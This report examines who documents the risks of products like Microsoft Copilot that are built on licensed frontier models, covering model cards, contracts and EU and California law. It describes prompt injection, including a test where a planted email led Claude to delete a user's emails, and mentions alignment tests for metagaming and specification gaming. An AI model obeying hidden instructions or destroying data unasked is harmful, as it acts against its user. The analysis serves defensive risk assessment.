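# Risk documentation for products built on licensed frontier AI models

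## Who builds what in a product that runs on someone else's model

Companies that sell AI publish documents on what their systems can do, where they fail, and what the company has done to limit harm. Employers, schools, regulators and ordinary users depend on these documents because few can examine the technology themselves. Documenting a product is simplest when one company trains the model and sells it directly, but often the company whose name is on the product did not train the model inside it. Microsoft's Copilot assistants run mostly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, Apple built its newest models with help from Google's Gemini, and most AI agents sold to businesses run on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

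*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) traces how this came about. Twenty years ago, a single organisation usually built a machine learning system from end to end. Firms then began to share datasets, buy in data labelling and adapt one another's models. After 2022, large general-purpose models let a company build on a base that somebody else had paid to train. Hopkins and colleagues regard this division of labour as a sign of a maturing industry. However, it scatters knowledge of the risks across several companies.

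### The four parties

The model developer trains the model and licenses it to others. The model is usually a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. A cloud host runs the model on its servers and returns an output each time a program sends it text. The deployer builds a product on the model and ships it under its own name. The customer organisation is the employer, school or public body that buys the product and lets people use it.

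One company can hold several of these roles. Microsoft is the deployer of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and Teams, and it hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, its own cloud. To a small extent, it is now also a model developer for Copilot. Stan (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that Microsoft had begun to route some features to its in-house MAI models, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still handled most of Copilot's traffic.

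The roles are different with Anthropic's Claude. According to Microsoft's instructions for administrators, Anthropic has been a subprocessor of Microsoft since January 2026. This means Anthropic handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's contract terms, and a customer's administrator can switch its models off. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, Copilot's requests to Claude leave Azure for Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mostly in the United States. Companies that build their own products can get Claude on Azure through Microsoft's Foundry service, so the same model can have different hosts.

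A developer may also supply more than the model. Copilot Cowork is an agent, an AI product that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools to do things such as send email or edit files. It includes technology behind Claude Cowork, Anthropic's own agent, according to Virtualization Review's *As with VS Code, Microsoft Foundry Meets Claude on Its Own Terms* (2026).

The word "deployer" has a different meaning in European law. Under the EU's AI Act, the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name is a "provider", and the organisation that uses the system in its work is a "deployer". An accounting firm that buys Copilot is a deployer under the Act, and Microsoft is a provider. Microsoft has used the word both ways. It called itself a "developer and deployer" in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, but its 2026 Copilot documentation gives advice to "deployers", meaning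 its customers.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee of that accounting firm asks Copilot in Outlook to answer a client using last month's correspondence. Microsoft's documentation describes the path of such a request, and control changes hands several times.

The employee writes the prompt, and the firm decides who gets a licence and which features they see. Anyone with access can test the product by entering an awkward prompt and checking the response, but this tests the whole chain at once, so it seldom shows which part failed.

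Copilot then searches for documents or other material to add to the prompt so that the model can base its answer on them, which engineers call grounding. According to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*, it can draw on the user's emails, files, chats and meetings, on the web, and on whatever the user attaches. It can retrieve only what the employee already has permission to open. Microsoft's software picks the passages, but the firm's administrators decided who may open which folder, perhaps years earlier and for other reasons. Microsoft can test its retrieval on invented organisations, but only the firm can discover that, for example, somebody once shared the payroll folder with all staff and Copilot will now find it for any of them who asks.

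Copilot then sends the model the enlarged prompt along with Microsoft's standing instructions, known as the system prompt or, in Microsoft's terms, also the metaprompt. These instructions might tell the model to "communicate in the user's language of choice". The model used varies by task. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) describes an automatic router that selects a model based on quality, speed and cost; employees can also pick an OpenAI or Anthropic model themselves, within their employer's policy. By September 2026 the available models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, according to *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* (rquickenden, 2026). Microsoft's overview of AI subprocessors says that Researcher, a Copilot agent that writes reports, can draft with one model and revise with another.

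The developer shaped the model's behaviour in training and can test it at length before release. It cannot test the model on the accounting firm's letters, and it can test it with Microsoft's instructions only if Microsoft shares them. Microsoft can test the model and its own instructions together. In a 2024 report, Microsoft described red teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose, at both the model and the application layer. In its guide to the models in its online services, Microsoft adds that the developers run their own safety evaluations in addition to Microsoft's. An outside researcher can rent the same model from its developer, but would then be testing it without Copilot.

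Copilot checks the model's output before anyone at the firm sees it. Classifiers, which are smaller programs that sort text into categories such as violence or self-harm, flag problem passages, and Copilot may then withhold the text or steer the conversation to another topic. Copilot also runs security, privacy and compliance checks. Microsoft controls nearly all of this, though administrators can change some content filter settings. Only Microsoft can test the filter separately from the model. Customers see only the combined result, and a polite refusal looks much the same whether the model or a filter produced it.

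In the last step, the employee reads the draft and sends it, edits it or throws it away. The firm can test this step too, by comparing a sample of drafts with the correspondence. Only the firm knows what its staff do with the drafts and whether they read them first.

### Why the same model carries different risks

Microsoft's Copilot Chat uses the same orchestrator (the program that moves a request from stage to stage) as Microsoft 365 Copilot. But unlike Microsoft 365 Copilot, it cannot fetch the organisation's files, emails or chats by itself, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*. The user has to paste or upload them, or use an agent that has access.

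Prompt injection is the use of hidden instructions in a web page, file or message to make an AI product act against its user's wishes. The harm to the user depends on the product's grounding, tools and permissions, none of which the model developer chose. Suppose a model sometimes follows hidden instructions, and does so equally often in three products. In Copilot Chat with nothing attached, a web page containing such instructions can distort an answer. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the instructions can arrive in an ordinary email, and the model has access to confidential files when it reads them. Copilot Cowork has tools for acting in Outlook and Teams, so there the model could send a message to the wrong person unless an approval step stops it.

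Other parts of the product matter in the same way. A system prompt can limit a model to one task or let it discuss anything. Memory, which stores facts from earlier conversations, can bring back a mistake or a planted instruction weeks later. A strict filter catches some of the model's errors but may also block legitimate work, which is presumably why Microsoft lets administrators adjust it. The harm from an error also depends on who is using the product and for what. Microsoft gives the example of a doctor who accepts an incorrect output; the same output would do no harm in a brainstorming session.

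The product also depends on the model, so a change to the model can disrupt a product whose own parts have stayed the same. Hopkins and colleagues represent the supply chain as a graph in which each node is a component and each arrow runs from a component to another that depends on it. A function *h*ᵥ stands for whatever turns the inputs of component *v* into *v*. Control at *v* is "dispersed" when some change upstream alters *v*'s behaviour and no new choice of *h*ᵥ can restore it. Their analysis covers only models and datasets, so applying it to Copilot stretches it slightly, but it fits well if *h*ᵥ is taken to be everything Microsoft adds. If a new version of Claude is less cautious than the old one, Microsoft can rewrite its instructions, tighten its filters or switch to another supplier, but it cannot retrain the model. Whether these measures are enough will vary from case to case,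 and only testing the finished product can settle it.

### Dividing the responsibility

Microsoft's shared responsibility model, which it carried over from cloud computing, divides an AI product into three layers. The platform layer runs the AI model and filters its inputs and outputs. The application layer is the product itself, including its grounding, plugins and interface. The usage layer covers users' accounts, their training and the rules for acceptable use. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security.

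The customer's responsibilities depend on what it buys. According to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, when a customer buys a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application, including its safety systems and the management of the model over its lifetime. The customer still has to manage access, classify its data, train its staff, make sure someone reviews the outputs, and work out which laws apply. A customer that builds its own application on Azure takes on much more, because it selects the model, writes the prompts, connects the business systems and designs the application's safeguards. Microsoft recommends starting with finished products for this reason.

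The scheme is clear, but it has columns only for Microsoft and the customer, not for the model developer. That made some sense while Microsoft hosted every model in Copilot. It fits less well when Anthropic both trains and runs the model, because Microsoft is then accountable to the customer for a model it can test, configure or replace but cannot change internally.

A more recent scheme does give the developer a place. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, published CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) in May. Its principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI works through the case of a customer service chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection:

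- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility, and for recording known weaknesses in the model card.
- The platform provider answers for keeping one customer's processes apart from another's, which limits the damage.
- The application developer answers for the guardrails and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The organisation that put the chatbot to use answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and responding to the incident.

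This framework is voluntary. It also assumes that someone can separate a product's components and identify which one failed, which Hopkins and colleagues doubt. They argue that AI components blend like the ingredients of a soup, and that different combinations of upstream components can produce the same behaviour in the final product. Their clearest example is a model that a second company has trained further, where the two companies' contributions merge. In a product like Copilot, however, the filter, the instructions and the retrieval stay separate, and a Microsoft engineer can switch them off one at a time. Customers and other outsiders cannot, so the soup comparison is still fair from their position.

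### The documents

Each party that writes about risk does so in its own type of document, for its own readers.

| Document | Who writes it | For whom | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Model developer | Companies that build on the model, researchers, the public | The model's origin, intended uses, test results and limits |
| System card | Model developer | The same readers | Usually a longer account, with safeguards and tests for severe risks |
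| Transparency note | Microsoft (older type) | Customers and users | How an AI product works, its limits and the steps against its risks |
| Application card | Microsoft, from 2026 | Customers, users and people whom the product affects | The same ground, for a finished application |
| Platform card | Microsoft, from 2026 | Companies that build on a Microsoft AI service | The same ground, for the service |
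| Responsible AI impact assessment | The Microsoft team that develops the product | Microsoft's internal review | Possible harms and the planned measures against them |
| Data protection impact assessment | Usually the customer organisation | Its own management and, in some cases, the regulator | Risks to people's personal data, where European or UK law requires it |

The distinction between a model card and a system card is loose, and developers differ in which name they use. What they should provide to the companies that build on their models is better settled, at least as a recommendation. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, recommends that model providers give those companies clear documentation on appropriate uses, limitations, ways to reduce risk and safe development practices. It leaves the risks of a particular deployment largely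 to the downstream developers, which it describes as having "a crucial role" in anticipating them.

Microsoft's card for Copilot, in turn, refers readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for more on the models. Customers who follow the links learn about the models from companies that do not run Copilot, and about Copilot from Microsoft, which for the most part did not train the models. The accounting firm wants to know how likely Copilot is to put one client's figures into a letter to another. That depends on the model, what Microsoft has built around it, and the firm's own folders, which leaves open who should document the risk.

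## What the model developer documents and hands on

The answer to the accounting firm's question about misdirected figures depends partly on the model, and the developer's model card is usually the most complete public description of that model. But the card does not describe Copilot, and some of its results come from a version of the model that Copilot does not use.

### What the cards test

Anthropic's newest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card section by section, covering biological threats, autonomy, cyberattacks, harmful requests, influence campaigns run by agents, prompt injection, and findings from METR, an outside organisation that measures what AI models can do. The contents page of another Anthropic card, which follows the same order, shows the tests in more detail. Under harmful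 requests, Anthropic tests single messages and longer conversations, and includes harmless messages to check whether the model refuses too much. Separate tests cover child safety, self-harm, eating disorders, political even-handedness and elections. The alignment section includes honesty, and there Anthropic looks for deception and for willingness to help a user do harm.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later. Most of the changes concerned alignment. OpenAI explained which tests it had built after training and how its honeypots, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, related to what the model had seen in training. It also reports on "metagaming", when a model reasons about how it will be graded. Deployers should take seriously the revised card's warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model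 is reliable in other settings. In a separate summary, OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests to agents, such as requests to help plan a violent attack or commit fraud, more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and applies age limits more consistently.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than ninety pages long. Google assesses whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with cyberattacks, or with manipulating people. It also assesses loss of control, which includes the model's ability to speed up AI research. An alignment chapter covers cheating, overreach and "specification gaming", in which a model follows the literal wording of a task without achieving its purpose.

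Google's smaller models have shorter cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* mentions "general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations" and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on limitations and acceptable use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) states that the model is based on 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, dates the 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash cards 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. A deployer keeping up with the Flash models had three cards to read in six weeks, at least one of which depended on an earlier one.

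### Which version the developer tested

A developer can test the bare model, the model with its own safeguards switched on, or a finished product such as its own chatbot. Each gives a different result, and a deployer that mixes them up will expect protection it does not have.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved. In its September card for the previous versions, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 far stronger than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it used to compare them, such as ExploitBench. Those scores show what the model can do for an approved organisation. A deployer that rents Fable 5.1 should expect less,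 because Fable's safeguards block some of the riskier exchanges.

In June 2026, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5, found a low level of misaligned behaviour, and concluded that Fable 5 would be similar because the two are versions of the same model. This inference seems reasonable when versions differ only in their misuse filters, but it is much weaker when their instructions differ too. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic compared claude.ai, its own chatbot, with the API (the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to the model) without a system prompt. The safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better, both in single messages and in longer conversations.

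OpenAI's summary compares Astra with an earlier model, partly on difficult requests from real use, so its results presumably describe the model more than any product. OpenAI's cards for coding agents also cover the product. The GPT-5.2-Codex card separates measures in the model, such as safety training against harmful tasks and prompt injection, from measures in the product, such as running the agent in a sealed-off environment and letting customers restrict its network access.

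Google's report has separate chapters on what Argon can do and on how well the safeguards against misuse work. The capability chapters include sections on elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's full ability. Google tests the safeguards for coverage (whether they catch the kinds of request they should) and for how well they withstand jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules.

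| Result | What the developer tested | What a deployer can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber scores for Mythos 5.1 | The model without Fable's full safeguards | What the model is able to do, which is more than Fable allows |
| Anthropic's harmful request tests of Opus 5 | The API without a system prompt, and claude.ai with one | A starting point, and evidence that instructions matter |
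| Anthropic's tests of malicious use of Claude Code | Anthropic's own coding agent | How the model behaves with Anthropic's tools |
| OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol | Two models, presumably outside any one product | Whether an upgrade is likely to help |
| Google's capability assessments of Argon | The model, pushed to show its full ability | An estimate of the worst case |
| Google's tests of misuse safeguards | The model with Google's protections | How good the protection is while Google's safeguards are running |

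None of these rows describes a model with the deployer's instructions, documents and tools. Google (2026) describes one launch review for frontier models and separate reviews for the applications built on them. A company that licenses a Google model benefits from the model review but has to conduct the application review itself.

### Which safeguards reach the deployer

Safety training always reaches the deployer, because it is part of the model. A model trained to refuse help with a nerve agent will tend to refuse on any server and in any product. A deployer can still weaken that training by training the model further. Tang, Li and colleagues cite an industry study in which some retrained models were 21 times more likely than the originals to produce toxic text.

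Filters that run beside the model are less certain to come with it. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards are why it can offer the model to everyone, so a deployer that rents Fable from Anthropic presumably gets them. Approved Mythos customers get fewer safeguards. Google has a similar arrangement for Argon, called the Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that Google was releasing the model first to a select group of security specialists. Two customers of the same developer can therefore have the same model with different protections, and a deployer may learn more about which protections it has from its contract than from the card.

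With a cloud host, the answer also depends on who runs the servers. Even within Copilot, different parties run the servers for OpenAI's models and for Claude. A deployer that moves a model from one host to another should therefore ask which filters move with it, and test them again.

Google also lists monitoring and action against abusive accounts among its safeguards, but these probably work less well when someone uses Gemini through another company's product. When the accounting firm's employee does this, Google may see only the deployer's account. It can warn or suspend the deployer, but the deployer has to identify the employee.

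A company that uses Opus 5 through the API does not get the system prompt that improved the model's behaviour on claude.ai, so it has to write its own. It also has to build the permissions, the approval steps, the limits on network access and the checks on retrieved documents. Developers do give advice. For example, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* covers approvals, refusals and instructions written for earlier models, and warns that the new model behaves differently in a few ways. Deployers therefore have to retest even a good system prompt whenever they change models.

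### One prompt injection figure

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025) reports how often attacks succeeded against Claude for Chrome, an agent that reads web pages and clicks, types and fills in forms for the user. Across 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without Anthropic's new safeguards and 11.2% succeeded with them. In one attack that worked before the new safeguards, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Both rates are for a 2025 model, so they are a poor guide to Claude's resistance today, but newer rates can be read the same way.

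Most of the safeguards were part of the product. Anthropic let users decide which sites Claude could visit, made it ask before risky actions, improved the system prompt and blocked some types of website. Anthropic had also begun testing classifiers to detect suspicious instructions.

Suppose another company had built an email agent on the same model through the API. It could not have claimed the 11.2% rate, because it would have had none of those safeguards until it built them. The 23.6% rate would not have applied either, because "without safeguards" still meant Claude using Anthropic's browser tools and facing attacks that Anthropic's testers had chosen for a browser. An email agent reads different material and can do different damage, so its true rate could have been higher or lower, and we can't tell which from these two figures.

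The company could have drawn weaker conclusions. The model sometimes obeyed hidden instructions, so the agent needed defences outside the model. Defences like Anthropic's could cut the rate by about half, at least in a browser. They left a good deal of risk, so the agent should not have been able to do anything irreversible without approval.

The rates also apply only when somebody attacks. If *p* is the share of attacks that succeed, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten attacks, the chance is about 93% at the higher rate and 70% at the lower one, so halving the success rate helps much less than it seems to if one success could do serious harm. This is only a rough guide, because attackers reuse what works and real attacks are therefore not independent. The developer cannot supply *n*, which depends on how much untrusted text the product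 reads and how attractive a target it is, so the deployer has to estimate it. The deployer also has to measure *p* by attacking its own finished product.

### How people write and use the documents

There is less research on how companies use these cards than on what the cards contain. For *Navigating Uncertainties* (2026), Tang, Li and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States and the European Union who had documented generative AI models on open platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub. Some had trained models from scratch, but most had adapted other people's. The interviews lasted 30 to 65 minutes, and nine participants also let the team analyse their documents.

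Many participants were unsure what to report and how to measure it. Several chose whatever was easiest to test. One tested his image and language model for bias with a well-known benchmark because it was simple to run and others had used it. He left out hallucinations because he rarely saw companies test for them. Another participant asked why anyone would want to share a model's weaknesses. A third admitted that his start-up prioritized efficiency figures, which help sell the model, over tests for bias and false statements.

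Participants also disagreed about who was responsible for checking models and reporting bias. One thought he did not need to report bias because the training data was public and somebody else was probably checking it. The start-up's documentation told users to check the model's quality again in their own application. This advice is sound and close to OpenAI's warning about Astra, but it works only if the next company runs those checks. The same participant said his firm tested far more thoroughly when it made a model for a particular customer, who wanted proof that the model worked for their purpose.

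The participants saw little sign that anyone read their documentation. One had documented ethical issues at length but never received a comment on the section about bias. Another said his users skipped the documents and asked him questions on Discord, a chat service. A participant who used other people's models found the model cards too long.

The sample is small, and it leaves out the licensed models that products such as Copilot are built on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have safety teams and large customers who can ask questions, so their documents are probably better. But they have the same temptation to report what is easy to measure or what sells, and the same uncertainty about what happens to a model after they hand it on.

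### What developers disclose about use downstream

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 36 of which concern what happens downstream. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the index team gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic.

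The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall may come from changes to the test, because the team rewrote the indicators and says it made several of them stricter. But some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, had published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but no longer did.

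IBM scored 95, and the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the developers behind most business products, were not among the most open. They fell in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. The scores predate all the 2026 cards described above, and some may have changed since.

Several indicators ask for things a deployer would want to know:

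- which protections the developer provides for outside companies that build on the model, and for business customers;
- the system prompt;
- a log of changes to the model and a policy for retiring old versions;
- whether the main distribution channels serve a compressed version, which may behave differently from the one the developer tested.

Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. Developers usually published evaluations, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Deployers therefore cannot easily tell whether a high score reflects ability or familiarity with the test, which gives them another reason to run tests with their own material.

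Information about how a model is used after release has to be passed back up the supply chain, and Partnership on AI has studied how this might work. For its progress report *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Tanjaya and Pratt drew on more than 30 contributors from industry, universities and civil society, and collected over 70 examples of current practice. They recommend that companies share usage information, support research into the models' effects on society, report incidents and policy violations, and publish what they learn from user feedback.

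Tanjaya and Pratt also explain that this is difficult because there are no agreed standards for such reports, companies have little incentive to publish them, and the systems for sharing data between companies are limited. They want industry, researchers and civil society to agree on norms first, which could later become technical standards. They also want governments to consider where rules are necessary and to plan national monitoring of AI after release.

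Such information could easily get lost. In the accounting firm's case, the client who received the letter with the misdirected figures would notice first and tell the firm. Microsoft would find out if the firm reported it, and the model developer would find out if Microsoft passed it on. By then the developer might have released another model, with a new card.

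## How contracts and law divide the duty to document

Contracts mostly determine whether the accounting firm has to report the misdirected figures to Microsoft, and whether Microsoft has to report them to the model developer. Microsoft presumably negotiated its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but most deployers accept the developers' standard terms, which are public.

### What the standard terms require

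Each developer spreads its rules over several documents. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern its dealings with businesses, and its *Usage Policy* lists banned uses and sets conditions for risky ones. OpenAI's equivalents are a services agreement, its *Usage policies* (2026) and its *Service terms* (2026). Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) cover companies that use Gemini through Google's developer interface, while Google Cloud has separate terms.

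| What the deployer must do | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are dealing with AI | Yes, for consumer chatbots and for agents that talk to outsiders | Only for certain features, such as synthetic voices | No general duty in these terms |
| Test for its own use | Judge whether outputs suit the use | Judge whether outputs are accurate and appropriate for the use | Choose suitable safety settings and tools for checking facts |
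| Add human review | A qualified person, in 11 high-risk areas | Before high-stakes actions in sensitive areas | Supervise agents, and never automatically bypass a request for human confirmation |
| Report problems | Compromised or attacked accounts | Unauthorised access | No duty in these terms |
| Publish a risk document | No | No | No |

None of these documents requires a deployer to publish an account of its product's risks, or even to keep one internally. The nearest equivalent is a short warning that Anthropic's terms require deployers to give users, telling them to check factual statements before relying on them because they may be false, incomplete or out of date.

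Where Anthropic requires deployers to tell users that they are dealing with AI, deployers can do so in the interface or at the start of each session. They do not have to name Anthropic, Claude or the model. Users therefore learn that they are talking to an AI, but they may not know which model card applies to it.

All three developers leave the deployer to find out whether the model suits the deployer's purpose. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for this, and a version that the US government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026 has the same wording. The developers do not specify which tests to run, what result is good enough or what records to keep.

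They also restrict adversarial testing. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and bypassing its safeguards, although it allows model evaluation within its rules. Anthropic bans jailbreaking and prompt injection without its prior authorisation, and Google forbids attempts to bypass its protections. The developers probably don't mean to punish customers for test attacks on their own email agents, but a careful deployer would get written permission first.

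Anthropic's rules on human review are more exact. If the accounting firm built its own assistant on Claude and used it to advise a private client on tax deductions, or to prepare a tax return for the client to sign, Anthropic would count that use as high-risk. A qualified person with authority to change the advice would have to review it before it went out, and the firm would have to tell the client that it had used AI. An internal summary of the client's letters would be exempt because it is not the advice. The other high-risk areas include medical treatment, credit, insurance, housing, employment and public benefits. An earlier version of the rules applied only to output that reached consumers. The current version covers anyone who uses Claude for such advice or decisions, including an employer that ranks job applicants with it.

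OpenAI has a similar list of sensitive areas but does not define what a proper review involves. It also requires a licensed professional to be involved in any tool that gives tailored advice that requires a licence. Google is stricter on medicine and bars developers from using the Gemini API to give medical advice.

Anthropic comes closest to asking for a risk assessment in its rules on hardware. It says companies that connect Claude to machines should consider what could go wrong, whom it could affect, and how much control they keep, including if somebody manipulates the model through prompt injection, but it does not ask them to write this down.

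Reporting duties are narrow. Anthropic invites users to report inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs, by email or with a button in its products, but does not require them to. A deployer that finds its product mixing up two clients can fix the problem without telling anyone. According to the changelog in its usage policies, OpenAI once required companies to submit their applications for review. In October 2022, it stopped making them wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register applications, relying instead on monitoring for violations. Reviewing every application would hardly be practical today, but OpenAI gave up a regular source of information about how companies were using its models.

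The terms also leave deployers with most of the cost of failure. Anthropic supplies its service "as is", without promising that outputs are accurate or fit for a particular purpose. It limits each side's liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, except where one side has agreed to cover the other against outside claims. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a similar limit, with more exceptions, and customers must cover OpenAI's costs if somebody brings a claim related to their applications. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but it does not guarantee that content will be accurate, so the warranty would help more with a missing feature than with a wrong answer. Large buyers can get better terms. For example, OpenAI has removed the clause that makes customers cover its costs from the US government's version.

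A deployer that must pay for failures has good reason to test its product. It may also have reason to keep the results private, since a published list of known weaknesses could help someone sue it.

### What a subprocessor agreement covers

Microsoft added Anthropic to its subprocessors in January 2026 and OpenAI in June. A subprocessor agreement is about data, so these additions do not mean that Microsoft vouches for how the two companies' models behave.

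Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a supplier that handles personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation before it brings in another company. The supplier must bind that company to the same data protection obligations, and remains liable to the customer if the company breaks them. These agreements typically cover what the company may do with the data, how it must protect them and when it must delete them. The developers' standard terms contain similar promises. Anthropic may not train models on business customers' content, and OpenAI may not use such content to develop its services unless the customer agrees. Google does not use paying customers' prompts to improve its products, but logs them for a limited time to detect abuse.

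None of this covers how often the model invents a figure or obeys a hidden instruction. Claude could receive a client's correspondence with permission and then write that client's figures into a letter to another client, even if Anthropic stored the correspondence securely, deleted it on time and never trained on it. If the first client is a private individual, the firm may have a data breach, and data protection law would then matter a good deal. But the firm could not have learned from the list of subprocessors how likely the mistake was.

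The list is also a poor guide to changes in the product. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on Azure to power Copilot for years before June 2026. OpenAI's new entry suggests that the company may now handle some customers' data itself, but it does not mean that Copilot has a different model. Microsoft can also replace one OpenAI model with the next without changing the list.

### Who writes what under the EU AI Act

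Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep a technical file for regulators and to prepare separate information for the companies that build on their models. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began, but this extension does not cover the GPT, Claude and Gemini models released this year.

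The information for product makers must let them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the types of system that can include it;
- the acceptable use policy and the licence;
- the model's architecture, size, and input and output formats;
- the technical requirements for building it into a product;
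- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected them.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, compares this information to a model card and expects product makers to base their own documents on it. The comparison is a little generous, because Annex XII does not specifically call for safety test results, which fill much of the cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Developers of the most powerful models must put their evaluation results in the technical file, but that file is for regulators. A deployer could therefore receive everything on the Annex XII list without learning how often the model follows hidden instructions. To get that figure, the deployer would have to argue that "limitations" covers it, which seems reasonable, or find it in a card the developer has published.

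If a product is high-risk, for example because employers use it to select staff, the company that ships it has its own duty to manage the risks, write technical documentation on the whole system and give customers instructions for use. Teichmann notes that customers must follow those instructions, train their staff, oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

Under Article 25, a company takes over the product maker's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the accounting firm set up Copilot to rank job applicants, it might have to write the technical documentation itself. Microsoft would normally have to help by providing information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. Article 25 also requires the maker of a high-risk system and its component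 suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the suppliers will provide.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 for some systems, so a deployer needs to confirm the date for its own type of product. The rules would not help much with the misdirected letter, because an assistant that drafts business correspondence is presumably not high-risk, and the Act does not require Microsoft to write a full risk document for it.

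### When changing a model makes a company its developer

A deployer that trains a licensed model further may count as a model developer under the law. Teichmann, citing earlier work by Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, describes the point at which this happens as one of the Act's most significant grey areas. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company generally becomes the developer of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

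Few deployers will come near this threshold. Suppose the original model took 10²⁶ calculations to train and a deployer adapts it with 10²². The threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵, more than three thousand times what the deployer used. Developers are secretive about how much computing power they use, so the deployer probably won't know the original figure. In that case, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ for a model in the Act's "systemic risk" class. Even before the guidelines appeared, the EU's AI Office expected very few companies to qualify, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). Those that qualify must document only their own changes and can rely on the original developer's documents for the rest.

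The test is easy to apply, but computing power is a weak guide to risk. A small amount of further training can undo a model's safety training, as in the industry study that Tang and colleagues cite. Most of what Microsoft adds to the models in Copilot, such as instructions, retrieval, filters and tools, involves no training, so it doesn't count towards the threshold.

### California's law

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, also focuses on developers. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. When they release a new model or substantially modify an existing one, they must publish a report covering its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and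 summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in their reports.

Unlike Article 53, SB 53 requires a public document, but the document is about catastrophic risks. A catastrophe here is an event, such as the use of a weapon or a cyberattack, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. SB 53 does not require a company that builds an email assistant on a licensed model to publish anything, or the model's developer to assess how the assistant might fail. Microsoft has an internal standard for its own products, and a customer may have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, but neither is a legal duty to publish a product's risks.

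### Who should carry the duty

Most of the risk documentation falls to deployers under contracts but to developers under the new laws. Researchers and industry groups are also divided over who should do it.

While the EU was still negotiating the Act, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that the duty should fall mainly on developers because of their knowledge and resources. A flaw in a general-purpose model can pass into every product built on it, and the companies that build those products often cannot inspect or correct the model. Williams and colleagues also consider developers a sensible place to start, because developers generally have the money to take effective measures. Testing by the developer could also be more efficient. If a thousand companies build on one model, a single good test by its developer could replace a thousand poorer ones.

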